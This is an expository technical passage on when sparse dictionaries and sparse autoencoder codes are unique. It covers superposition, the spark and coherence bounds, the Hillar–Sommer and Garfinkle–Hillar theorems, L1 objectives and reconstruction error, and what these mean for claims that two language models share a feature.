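# Uniqueness of Sparse Dictionaries and Criteria for Two Models Sharing a Feature

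## Features, superposition and sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionary learning represents each vector in a large collection as a weighted sum of a few directions from one fixed list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, apply it to language models. They record the vectors a model computes as it processes text, decompose them in this way, and try to identify what each direction represents, such as French text or a bug in a program. When they find similar directions in two models, they often say that the models share a feature. In doing so, they assume that each model has one correct decomposition and that some test can determine whether directions in two models are the same feature.

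Whether two models share a feature matters in practice. A label for a feature in one model, or a monitor that raises an alarm when the feature is active, applies to a second model only if that model has the same feature. Otherwise the label is wrong for the second model and the monitor measures something else, and neither failure produces an error message.

### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation vector*. In Pythia-160M, a small open model common in this research, the vector has 768 entries, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Interpreting each coordinate separately sometimes works at layers where each coordinate is the output of a single neuron, but many neurons are *polysemantic*,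 meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

A more general idea is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space, which need not line up with any coordinate axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a result about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. For example, the vector for the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*). Whether a word names a country can be a very complicated function of the text, and the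 hypothesis is only that the model stores the result by adding a vector in the "country" direction.

### Superposition

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but for any fixed tolerance, the number of *almost* orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a layer uses these almost orthogonal directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as a chain of inequalities, in which the number of features active on any one input is far smaller than the number of neurons, which is far smaller than the total number of features.

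Superposition causes interference, because when two directions overlap, a measurement along one also picks up some of the other. Interference matters less when features are rare, since two rare features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

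*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The feature directions $d_1, d_2, d_3$ are vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation vector is $x = 2d_1$, and its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives (2, 0, 0), which is exactly right. But if all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel and $x = 0$, the same vector as when no feature is present, so no method can tell the two cases apart. Recovery therefore depends on which features occur together as well as on their directions.

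Shi and colleagues also store two features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, but a readout that replaces negative values with zero approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer.

Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. If two features in a two-neuron layer are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions do not overlap.

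### Dictionaries and codes

Collect the candidate directions as the columns of a matrix $D$ and the picture becomes an equation:

$$x = Dz = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m .$$

The matrix $D$ is the *dictionary* and each column $d_i$ is an *atom*. The vector $z$ is the *sparse code* of $x$ and has at most $k$ non-zero coefficients out of $m$, where $k$ is much smaller than $m$. Real activation vectors satisfy the equation only approximately.

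An interpretability researcher observes only the vectors $x$, so both $D$ and the codes are unknown. Even if $D$ is known, the equation has infinitely many solutions when there are more atoms than dimensions. In the plane above, the three arrows sum to zero, so $2d_1$ and $3d_1 + d_2 + d_3$ are the same vector, but the first code uses one atom and the second uses three. Sparsity is therefore the only reason to hope that the decomposition is unique, and uniqueness theorems state when it is.

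### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns both a dictionary and a fast way to compute codes. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes two standard versions.

The *encoder* takes an activation vector $x$, subtracts a learned offset $b$, and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ with one row for each unit of the SAE. Every unit thereby gets a score. A simple nonlinear rule then turns most of the scores into zeros. In the older version, after the addition of a second offset $b_{\text{enc}}$, the rule is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

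$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

In the TopK version the rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all the others to zero, so that the researcher chooses the number of active units directly. The *decoder* rebuilds the activation vector from the code:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms, so the decoder is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over a very large number of tokens. The ReLU version also needs a penalty in the loss, $\lambda\|z\|_1$, proportional to the sum of the activations, because nothing else would keep the number of active units low. This penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. TopK needs no such penalty. A third rule, JumpReLU, gives each unit its own learned threshold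 and zeroes every score below it.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, with about 16,000 to a million units and targets of 10 to 150 active units per token.

Finding the best sparse code for a given vector is a hard search problem, so the encoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. The three arrows show that this can give the wrong code even when the dictionary is correct. If the encoder's rows are the arrows themselves, with no offsets, and the first two features are both present at strength 1, then the scores are $\tfrac{1}{2}$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and −1. ReLU turns these into the code ($\tfrac{1}{2}$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$, 0), which has both features at half their true strength.

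The loss also has no term that measures meaning. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active unit could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having an atom for every point in the space, but would reveal no structure. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are the right ones. Researchers can also look for sparse units outside SAEs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which transform each token's vector separately, are as sparse a basis as SAEs provide.

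### Features, latents and concepts

The literature uses "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses: single neurons, directions in activation space, elements of an SAE's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without fully committing to any. Comparing models requires separate names for three things.

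A *latent* is one unit of an SAE, together with its decoder direction and its activation on each token. McDougall and colleagues also use this word to distinguish what an SAE has learned from what the model represents. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. A *concept* is a property as a person would name it, such as "day of the week". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reserve "feature" for concepts a human can interpret, but that leaves no word for a property that a model represents and nobody has named. Elhage and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such a property, in which a protein-folding network discovers a chemical structure unknown to chemists. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) cites an argument by Hewitt and colleagues that humans and machines share some concepts,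 while others belong only to humans or only to machines.

Most latents get their labels from another language model, which reads passages where the latent is active and writes a description. A second step tests how well that description predicts the latent's activation on new text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) accuses Anthropic, which uses this method, of inconsistency because the company distinguishes sharply between extracted features and human concepts, yet relies on the two matching. The distinction between features and concepts is especially important when comparing models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a structure found for a concept may be only one of several internal representations of it. Two teams could therefore find different features even if each had a latent accurately labeled "Golden Gate Bridge".

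### What "unique" can mean

Swapping two atoms along with their coefficients leaves $Dz$ unchanged, as does doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficient. No amount of data can therefore determine the order or scale of the atoms, but neither matters for interpretation. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every atom length 1. The sign is also undetermined if coefficients may be negative, because $z_i d_i = (-z_i)(-d_i)$. ReLU makes all coefficients nonnegative, which fixes the sign. A dictionary is *identifiable* if the data determine it up to these harmless changes.

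That definition doesn't specify what the answer should agree with. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate two senses of identifiability in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. *Statistical* identifiability means that every training run gives the same answer, within some tolerance and up to simple changes such as reordering. *Structural* identifiability means that every run recovers, within some tolerance, the hidden quantity that the method is meant to find. For an SAE, that quantity is the features that the language model really uses.

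Runs can all be correct only if they agree. If every run ends within $\varepsilon$ of the true dictionary, after reordering, then any two runs end within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, by the triangle inequality.

The argument covers the whole dictionary, but a dictionary can also be partly right. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data built from 80 known features. They paired atoms one to one and averaged the cosine of the angle between the atoms in each pair, so that 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.95 between learned atoms and true features, but only 0.77 between two runs. Matching the true features requires only 80 good atoms, whereas the comparison between runs includes all 160. When a dictionary has more atoms than there are true features, several atoms can fit one feature about equally well, and different runs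 learn different ones.

But agreement between runs does not guarantee correctness. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in a dataset, returns the same axes on every run unless there are ties. Those axes are always at right angles, so they cannot be the features of a layer in superposition. SAEs can have a similar bias. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data in which 11 of 50 known features were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents at a time. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit, because it blended features that tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is too low, some path away from the true dictionary always lowers the loss. Because this bias comes from the loss and not from the random starting point, separate runs could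 agree closely and all be wrong.

With enough computing power, we can train an SAE twice on a real language model and directly measure whether the runs agree, but we can't directly measure whether either run found the true features, because nobody has a list of them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore defines identifiability for SAEs as agreement between runs and treats it as a prerequisite for finding any ground truth. The definition requires the codes to agree as well as the dictionaries, since two SAEs with the same atoms can still activate them on different tokens.

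### Three criteria of sameness

Whether two latents from different models count as the same feature depends on the criterion used to match them. They match by direction if their decoder directions are nearly the same (cosine similarity close to 1). They match by activation if they are active on the same tokens, with strengths that rise and fall together. They match by causal effect if adding each latent's direction to its own model's activations (*steering*), or removing it (*ablation*), changes the two models' outputs in the same way.

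## When a sparse code and its dictionary are unique

Without sparsity, no dictionary is unique. For any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $M$,

$$x = Dz = (DM)(M^{-1}z),$$

so the dictionary $DM$ with codes $M^{-1}z$ rebuilds every activation vector exactly as well as $D$ with codes $z$. Some choices of $M$ only reorder or rescale the atoms, which is harmless, but most replace each atom with a blend of several.

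Sparsity helps because most of these changes turn zero coefficients into non-zero ones. Suppose two sources lie in a plane, one along each axis, and each is active 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other, with a strength that varies continuously. If the atoms are the true axes, the average number of non-zero coefficients per vector is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Rotating both atoms by 45 degrees gives each source a component along both atoms, so both coefficients are non-zero whenever at least one source is active, which is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19$ per cent of the time. The average rises to 0.38. Keeping the first atom on its axis and moving only the second to the diagonal gives 0.29, so the true dictionary has the fewest non-zero coefficients.

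The argument depends on the sources being inactive most of the time. If both were always active, with independent Gaussian strengths of equal variance, the data would form a round cloud. Any pair of perpendicular axes would then give two independent, non-zero Gaussian coefficients, and no amount of data could distinguish one pair from another.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves a general version of the first example. If an invertible matrix turns every code with at most $k$ non-zero entries into another such code, and $k$ is smaller than the number of atoms, then the matrix can only reorder and rescale a code's entries. But a real dataset contains only some of the possible codes, and a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions maps some non-zero codes to zero. The uniqueness theorems address both complications.

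### Codes under a known dictionary

Suppose first that we know $D$ and want only the code. If $z$ and $z'$ are different $k$-sparse codes of the same vector, then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. So a second $k$-sparse code can exist only if some set of at most $2k$ atoms is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero with at least one non-zero weight. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) uses this argument to show that a code with fewer than spark/2 non-zero entries is sparser than every other code of the same vector.

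The converse also holds. If $2k$ atoms have a weighted sum of zero, with weights not all zero, moving half the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different $k$-sparse codes for one vector. The *spark condition*, that no two different $k$-sparse codes give the same vector, is therefore equivalent to every $2k$ atoms being linearly independent.

In $n$ dimensions the spark is at most $n + 1$, and a dictionary with random Gaussian entries reaches that maximum with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, such a dictionary has unique codes for every $k$ up to 384. But computing the spark of a particular dictionary is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code, which is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

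The *coherence* $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, is much easier to compute because it involves only pairs. Take any $p$ atoms of length 1 and write their inner products in a square table. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most $\mu$ in absolute value. If $(p-1)\mu < 1$, each diagonal entry is larger than the rest of its row put together, which forces the $p$ atoms to be linearly independent. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and every $k$-sparse code is unique if

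$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits this bound to work by Donoho, Elad and others in 2001 and 2003. It is much weaker than the spark bound. Any $m$ atoms in $n$ dimensions have a coherence of at least $\sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this minimum is 0.033, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only up to $k = 15$, even for the most evenly spread dictionary of that size.

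Unlike spark, coherence also guarantees that two fast methods will find the sparsest code under the same bound, as Bruckstein and colleagues show. One minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the other is a greedy search that adds one atom at a time.

Both bounds guarantee that every $k$-sparse code is unique, including contrived ones whose strengths match exactly, but a weaker condition is enough for typical codes. If every $k+1$ atoms are linearly independent, two different sets of $k$ atoms span different $k$-dimensional subspaces, which overlap only in a subspace of lower dimension. A vector whose strengths vary continuously almost never lies in the overlap, so it almost always has just one $k$-sparse code.

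Since real activation vectors satisfy $x = Dz$ only approximately, a second code that nearly fits is also a problem. The *restricted isometry property*, which *An Improved Lower Bound of The Spark With Application* (2012) credits to Candès and Tao, covers this case. A dictionary has the property for $2k$-sparse codes if there is a constant $\delta < 1$ such that

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

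for every code $z$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. The left-hand inequality implies the spark condition, because the difference between two distinct $k$-sparse codes cannot map to zero. It also limits the damage from errors. If two $k$-sparse codes both rebuild $x$ to within $\eta$, the codes are at most $2\eta/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ apart. Random dictionaries can have this property in surprisingly few dimensions: $n \ge Ck\log(m/k)$ is enough, where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$, $m$ or $k$.

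### Three arrows in a plane

The three arrows $d_1, d_2, d_3$ in the example of Shi and colleagues lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any two are linearly independent and all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3. The coherence is ½. The spark and coherence bounds both give $k < 1.5$, so one-atom codes are unique.

Two-atom codes are not unique if coefficients may be negative. The vector $d_1 + d_2$ equals $-d_3$, so it has both a two-atom code and a one-atom code. Most vectors have three two-atom codes, one for each pair of atoms. For example, $2d_1 + d_2 = d_1 - d_3 = -d_2 - 2d_3$.

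With non-negative coefficients, which ReLU enforces, the two-atom code is unique again. Two codes of the same vector differ by a multiple $t$ of $(1, 1, 1)$. Suppose both are non-negative and each has at least one zero. Moving from the first code to the second adds $t$ to a zero, so $t$ cannot be negative. Moving back adds $-t$ to a zero, so $t$ cannot be positive either, and the codes are identical. Geometrically, the arrows cut the plane into three sectors, and only the two arrows bordering a sector can build the vectors inside it. So theorems that allow signed codes can impose stricter conditions than an SAE needs.

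A unique code doesn't imply a unique dictionary. Suppose the data consist of non-negative two-atom mixtures in all proportions, so that they fill the plane. If we turn all three arrows by 10 degrees, every vector still has exactly one non-negative code with at most two atoms. We therefore can't tell the original arrows from the turned ones unless some vectors use fewer atoms or some mixtures are more common than others. But if every vector uses a single arrow, the data lie on three rays, which determine the dictionary.

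### An unknown dictionary

Hillar and Sommer asked when data of the form $x_i = Dz_i$, with $k$-sparse codes $z_i$, determine both the dictionary $D$ and the codes. They call the sparse coding of a dataset unique if every dictionary $B$ with $m$ atoms that reproduces all the data from $k$-sparse codes equals $D$ up to the order and scale of its atoms, with the codes reordered and rescaled to match.

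Their main theorem is that for any $k < m$ there is a list of

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

There exist $k$-sparse codes such that, whenever a dictionary satisfies the spark condition, the data it produces from those codes have a unique sparse coding. The rival dictionary $B$ does not have to satisfy the spark condition. This improves on an earlier theorem that restricted both dictionaries, because a learning algorithm cannot easily ensure that its own dictionary satisfies the condition.

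For $k = 1$ the proof is short and needs only $m$ data vectors, one along each atom, so that $x_i = d_i$. Suppose that $B$, with columns $b_1, \dots, b_m$, also rebuilds them from one-sparse codes. Each atom is then a multiple of a single column:

$$d_i = c_i\, b_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the number of the column. The factor $c_i$ cannot be zero, because $d_i$ would then be zero, and the spark condition rules that out. Two atoms $d_i$ and $d_j$ cannot use the same column either, because $d_i = (c_i/c_j)\,d_j$ would then be one vector with two different one-sparse codes. So the $m$ atoms use $m$ different columns, which is all of them, and $B$ is $D$ with its atoms reordered and rescaled.

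For larger $k$ the data contain mixtures of atoms, and the proof begins with the subspaces that groups of atoms span. The *support* of a code is the set of atoms it uses. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ supports of size $k$, and data vectors whose codes share a support lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. For each support, the list in the theorem has $k\binom{m}{k}$ codes, chosen so that any $k$ of them are linearly independent. The codes under $B$ also have only $\binom{m}{k}$ possible supports, so at least $k$ of the data vectors from each original support must share a support under $B$. Those $k$ vectors span the original subspace and lie in the span of $k$ columns of $B$, so the two subspaces are the same.

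The second step recovers the atoms by intersecting the subspaces. For $k = 2$ the subspaces are planes. If two pairs of columns of $B$ share one column $b$, their planes both contain the line through $b$. By the first step, these are also the planes of two different pairs of atoms of $D$. Under the spark condition, the planes of two pairs of atoms meet only in the span of the atoms the pairs share, so the two pairs must share exactly one atom, and $b$ lies along it. For general $k$, the same argument turns matching $k$-dimensional subspaces into matching $(k-1)$-dimensional ones, and repeating it gives matching lines, each spanned by one atom.

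By the theorem, codes are identifiable even when the atoms look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with 16 × 16 patches of natural photographs. Dictionary learning on the patches yields Gabor functions, which look like small blurred stripes. After a random matrix compresses the patches to half their dimension, dictionary learning yields atoms that look like noise. But correlating the new codes with the original patches recovers the Gabor functions, because the codes are the same as before. Two datasets built from the same codes through different linear maps therefore have different atoms, as do two models whose activation spaces differ by a rotation.

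### How much data the theorems need

With 16 atoms and $k = 3$, there are 560 supports, and the theorem's list has $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ codes. The list is this long partly because the same fixed codes must work for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. If the dictionary is chosen first and the codes are random, Hillar and Sommer need only $k + 1$ codes for each support, or 2,240 in total, for uniqueness with probability 1. If the supports are also random, some come up more often than others, and their bound for a 99 per cent chance of uniqueness is 224,000 codes.

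With 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$, the number of supports is about $3 \times 10^{96}$. The random version of the theorem needs about $10^{98}$ samples and the deterministic version about $4 \times 10^{194}$, both far more than any training run will ever use.

These counts are sufficient, but nobody has proved them necessary. They come from the step in which many vectors must share a support under $B$, even if this rival dictionary scatters the vectors over as many supports as possible. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeds with less data in computer experiments with moderate compression. For dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, cite a result by Cohen and Gillis that needs on the order of $m^3/(m-k)^2$ samples. For 16 atoms and $k = 3$, that is about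 24, up to a constant factor. An SAE trained on far fewer than $10^{98}$ tokens may therefore still have a unique dictionary, but these theorems can't establish it.

### Noise, missing combinations and surplus atoms

Hillar and Sommer's theorem assumes exact reconstruction, data from every support and the right number of atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) relaxed all three in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*.

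For noisy data, Garfinkle and Hillar proved that if $B$ and its $k$-sparse codes match every noiseless vector $Dz_i$ to within a small enough $\varepsilon$, then each atom of $D$ is within $C\varepsilon$ of an atom of $B$, after reordering and rescaling. The constant $C$ depends on the dictionary and the codes. It grows as the subspaces spanned by different groups of atoms get closer together, and when it is large, the guarantee covers only tiny errors. Garfinkle and Hillar give a formula for $C$, but evaluating it can take exponential time.

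Their second relaxation requires only a collection of supports in which every atom appears equally often and, for each atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common. For example, if $k = 4$ and 16 atoms are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid, the four rows and four columns are enough, because an atom's row and column share only that atom. These are 8 of the 1,820 possible supports. For $k = 3$, Garfinkle and Hillar's construction places the 16 atoms on a circle and uses the 16 sets of three consecutive atoms. It needs 17,936 samples, compared with 940,800 in the earlier deterministic theorem.

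This makes the theory more realistic, since no dataset contains every combination of features. The required number of samples is still impractical for large dictionaries, because the rival dictionary's codes may use any support. For 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$, the circle construction needs only 4,096 supports but about $5 \times 10^{101}$ samples. The number becomes practical if $k$ stays fixed as the dictionary grows, or if the rival's codes also use a limited number of supports.

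Restricting the supports can make a dictionary recoverable even when it fails the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar's example has six atoms in five dimensions: the five coordinate axes $e_1, \dots, e_5$ and $v = e_1 + e_3 + e_5$. With $k = 2$ the spark condition fails, because $e_1 + e_3 = v - e_5$. But if the six atoms are arranged in a circle and the data contain only mixtures of neighbors, $e_1$ and $e_3$ never occur together, and the data still determine the dictionary.

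The third relaxation is the most relevant to SAEs, whose width is a guess. Suppose that the true dictionary has $m$ atoms, the learned one has $\bar m > m$, and each true atom belongs to $r$ of the chosen supports. Then, provided that $\bar m(r-1) < mr$, the learned dictionary contains at least

$$m - (r-1)(\bar m - m)$$

of the true atoms, up to noise. In the circle with 16 atoms and $k = 3$, each atom belongs to three supports, so one surplus atom leaves a guarantee for 14 of the 16 and two surplus atoms leave a guarantee for 12. The theorem puts no constraint on the other learned atoms.

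For $k > 1$, $r$ is at least 2, so the guarantee no longer applies when the learned dictionary is twice as large as the true one. Song and colleagues' SAEs for artificial data were exactly that large yet recovered the true features well, so the bound on dictionary size is also sufficient but not necessary.

Garfinkle and Hillar also replaced the limit of $k$ atoms per vector with an objective that minimizes the total number of non-zero coefficients over the whole dataset. The same guarantees hold given more samples. This version is closer to a ReLU SAE, in which the number of active latents varies from token to token.

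### When a penalty replaces the count

The number of non-zero coefficients is hard to optimize because it jumps when a coefficient reaches zero. Many methods, including the older ReLU SAEs, therefore penalize the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, called the *L1 norm*. The two objectives give the same code when the dictionary is known and has low coherence, but they can give different dictionaries when the dictionary is unknown.

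Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, give an example with two perpendicular atoms. Each source is active 67 per cent of the time, independently of the other. When both are active, their strengths tend to be nearly equal or nearly opposite, so many of the vectors lie close to the diagonals. A vector has 1.34 non-zero coefficients on average with the true atoms and 1.78 with atoms rotated by 45 degrees, so minimizing the number of non-zero coefficients selects the true atoms. But the average L1 norm is 10.74 for the true atoms and 10.59 for the rotated ones, because the rotated atoms lie along the diagonals and a vector close to a diagonal then needs only one large coefficient. Even a perfect optimizer of the L1 norm would therefore return the wrong dictionary. The objective causes this failure, as it did when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's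 SAE blended features that occur together.

The true dictionary in this example is still a *sharp* local minimum, meaning that the loss rises in proportion to the distance from it, as $|x|$ does around zero and $x^2$ does not. Wang and colleagues proved that if the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum, it is the only one, apart from reorderings and sign changes of its atoms. Their theorem assumes infinite data, as many atoms as dimensions, and strengths that vary continuously. They suggest using sharpness to choose between the results of several training runs, since the wrong dictionary can have the lowest loss.

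Whether the true dictionary is a local minimum depends on coherence and sparsity. In *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, Wu and Yu (2018) found a condition for this that is sufficient and almost necessary when strengths are Gaussian and the dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions. The condition allows up to about $1/\mu^2$ active atoms per vector. With more than that, the true dictionary is generally not a local minimum. On the order of $m \log m$ samples are enough to determine whether it is.

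Non-negative codes also allow the atoms to be more similar. Wang and colleagues consider dictionaries in which every two atoms have the same cosine $\mu$. For large dictionaries with signed Gaussian strengths, the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum only if $\mu < 1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.2 for $k = 25$. If the strengths are the absolute values of Gaussian variables, it is a sharp local minimum for any $\mu$ below 1.

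A different objective can make the true dictionary the global minimum. Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, fix the scale of the codes so that each atom's coefficients have absolute values summing to 1 over the dataset. They then minimize the volume of the box whose edges are the atoms, which is the absolute value of the determinant of $D$. The true dictionary, with as many atoms as dimensions, is the only solution up to order and sign if its codes are scattered widely enough. In terms of the scaled codes $z_i$, this means that

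$$\sum_i |w \cdot z_i| \ge 1$$

for every vector $w$ of length 1, with equality only when $w$ lies along a coordinate axis.

This condition separates the two-source examples. Let $w$ point along a diagonal. If the sources are active 10 per cent of the time with independent Gaussian strengths, the sum is about 1.37, so the codes pass the test in this direction. For two Gaussian sources that are always active, the sum is exactly 1 in every direction, so they fail, as they should. In the example of Wang and colleagues, the sum is about 0.985, so minimizing volume would also choose the wrong atoms, with a volume of 28.0 compared with 28.9 for the true ones.

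Sun and Huang extended the approach to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, using a stronger scattering condition and an objective that combines volume with a weighted L1 norm. If every support is equally likely and strengths are Gaussian, the required number of samples grows as $(m^2/n)\log(m^2/n)$. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, that expression is about 220,000, but it leaves out a factor that depends on sparsity. With $k = 40$, their full bound on the probability of failure becomes useful only at about a billion samples, though SAEs can easily be trained on that many tokens.

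However, the guarantee applies only to the global minimum of their objective, and finding that minimum is NP-hard. Sun and Huang's algorithm alternates between improving the dictionary and improving the codes, and it is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

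## Which uniqueness conditions sparse autoencoders meet

The uniqueness theorems are about dictionaries and codes. An SAE also has an encoder, which may return the wrong codes, and a training procedure, which may stop at the wrong dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) worked out what a TopK SAE needs for Hillar and Sommer's theorem to apply. Their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, is the conference version of their *Position* paper.

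Every code must have at most $k$ non-zero entries. The reconstruction error must be zero, or close to it, on data that include the theorem's list of codes. The encoder $E$ must also recover every $k$-sparse code $f$ from the vector $Df$.

The round trip implies the spark condition, because if two $k$-sparse codes give the same vector, so that $Df = Df'$, then $f = E(Df) = E(Df') = f'$. Suppose two TopK SAEs trained on the same data both meet all these requirements. Their dictionaries then rebuild the same vectors from $k$-sparse codes and both satisfy the spark condition, so by Hillar and Sommer's theorem the dictionaries are the same up to order and scale.

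The weak point is the requirement that the data include the right codes. Whether they do depends on the process that generated the activation vectors, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this from a finite sample. They therefore treat high agreement between SAEs trained on a real model as evidence of approximate consistency, not as something the theorem guarantees. At realistic sizes the requirement certainly fails as stated, because the theorem calls for far more codes than any training run includes, although far fewer may be enough.

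### Exact sparsity

A TopK SAE meets the sparsity requirement by construction. This isn't evidence of sparse structure in the language model's activations, because TopK produces $k$-sparse codes for any activation vectors. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have no fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in a code, and Song and colleagues say that extending their argument to SAEs with variable sparsity would need new techniques.

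Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give a uniqueness theorem that covers ReLU. Their SAE has no offsets and no sparsity penalty, and its encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder. They assume that the inner product of any two feature directions is zero or negative, and that features are so rare that almost no vector contains two of them. They conclude that if the SAE has one latent per feature, only the true dictionary minimizes the reconstruction error.

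The proof works through the case of two perpendicular features and then asserts the general result, which is false. The three arrows at 120 degrees are a counterexample. Give the SAE the atoms $-\sqrt2\,d_1$, $-\sqrt2\,d_2$ and $-\sqrt2\,d_3$. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the first latent has a negative score and stays off, while the other two both have the score $\sqrt2/2$. The decoder then outputs

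$$\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\left(-\sqrt2\,d_2 - \sqrt2\,d_3\right) = -(d_2 + d_3) = d_1 .$$

By symmetry, the SAE also rebuilds the other two features perfectly, even though every atom points in the opposite direction to a true feature.

This wrong solution uses two latents to represent one feature, which ReLU without a penalty allows. A limit of one active latent would rule it out, by the $k = 1$ argument for Hillar and Sommer's theorem. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a similar failure in an artificial example with four features, where the loss was close to zero but the learned directions matched none of the features. So a limit on active latents well above the true number of active features can leave the dictionary undetermined even at zero error.

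### Near-zero reconstruction error

SAEs for language models clearly fail this requirement. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$ on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, after scaling the activation vectors to length 1. The mean squared error was 0.166, so a typical error vector is about 41 per cent as long as the activation vector.

Using more latents reduces the reconstruction error but doesn't eliminate it. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 12,288 latents on layer 9 of the same model, with about 110 active per token and a more accurate way of computing codes, and still left 7 per cent of the variance unexplained. The exact theorems therefore don't apply to these dictionaries, and any guarantee has to come from theorems that tolerate error.

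### The encoder and the amortization gap

When $k \ge 2$ and the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions ($m > n$), an ordinary encoder can't pass the round-trip test exactly. It gives latent $i$ the score $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is row $i$ of its matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ (adding offsets does not change the argument). The encoder can return every code with two active entries only if $w_i \cdot d_j$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}D$ would then be the $m \times m$ identity, which has rank $m$. But the rank of $W_{\text{enc}}D$ is at most $n$, because $W_{\text{enc}}$ has only $n$ columns.

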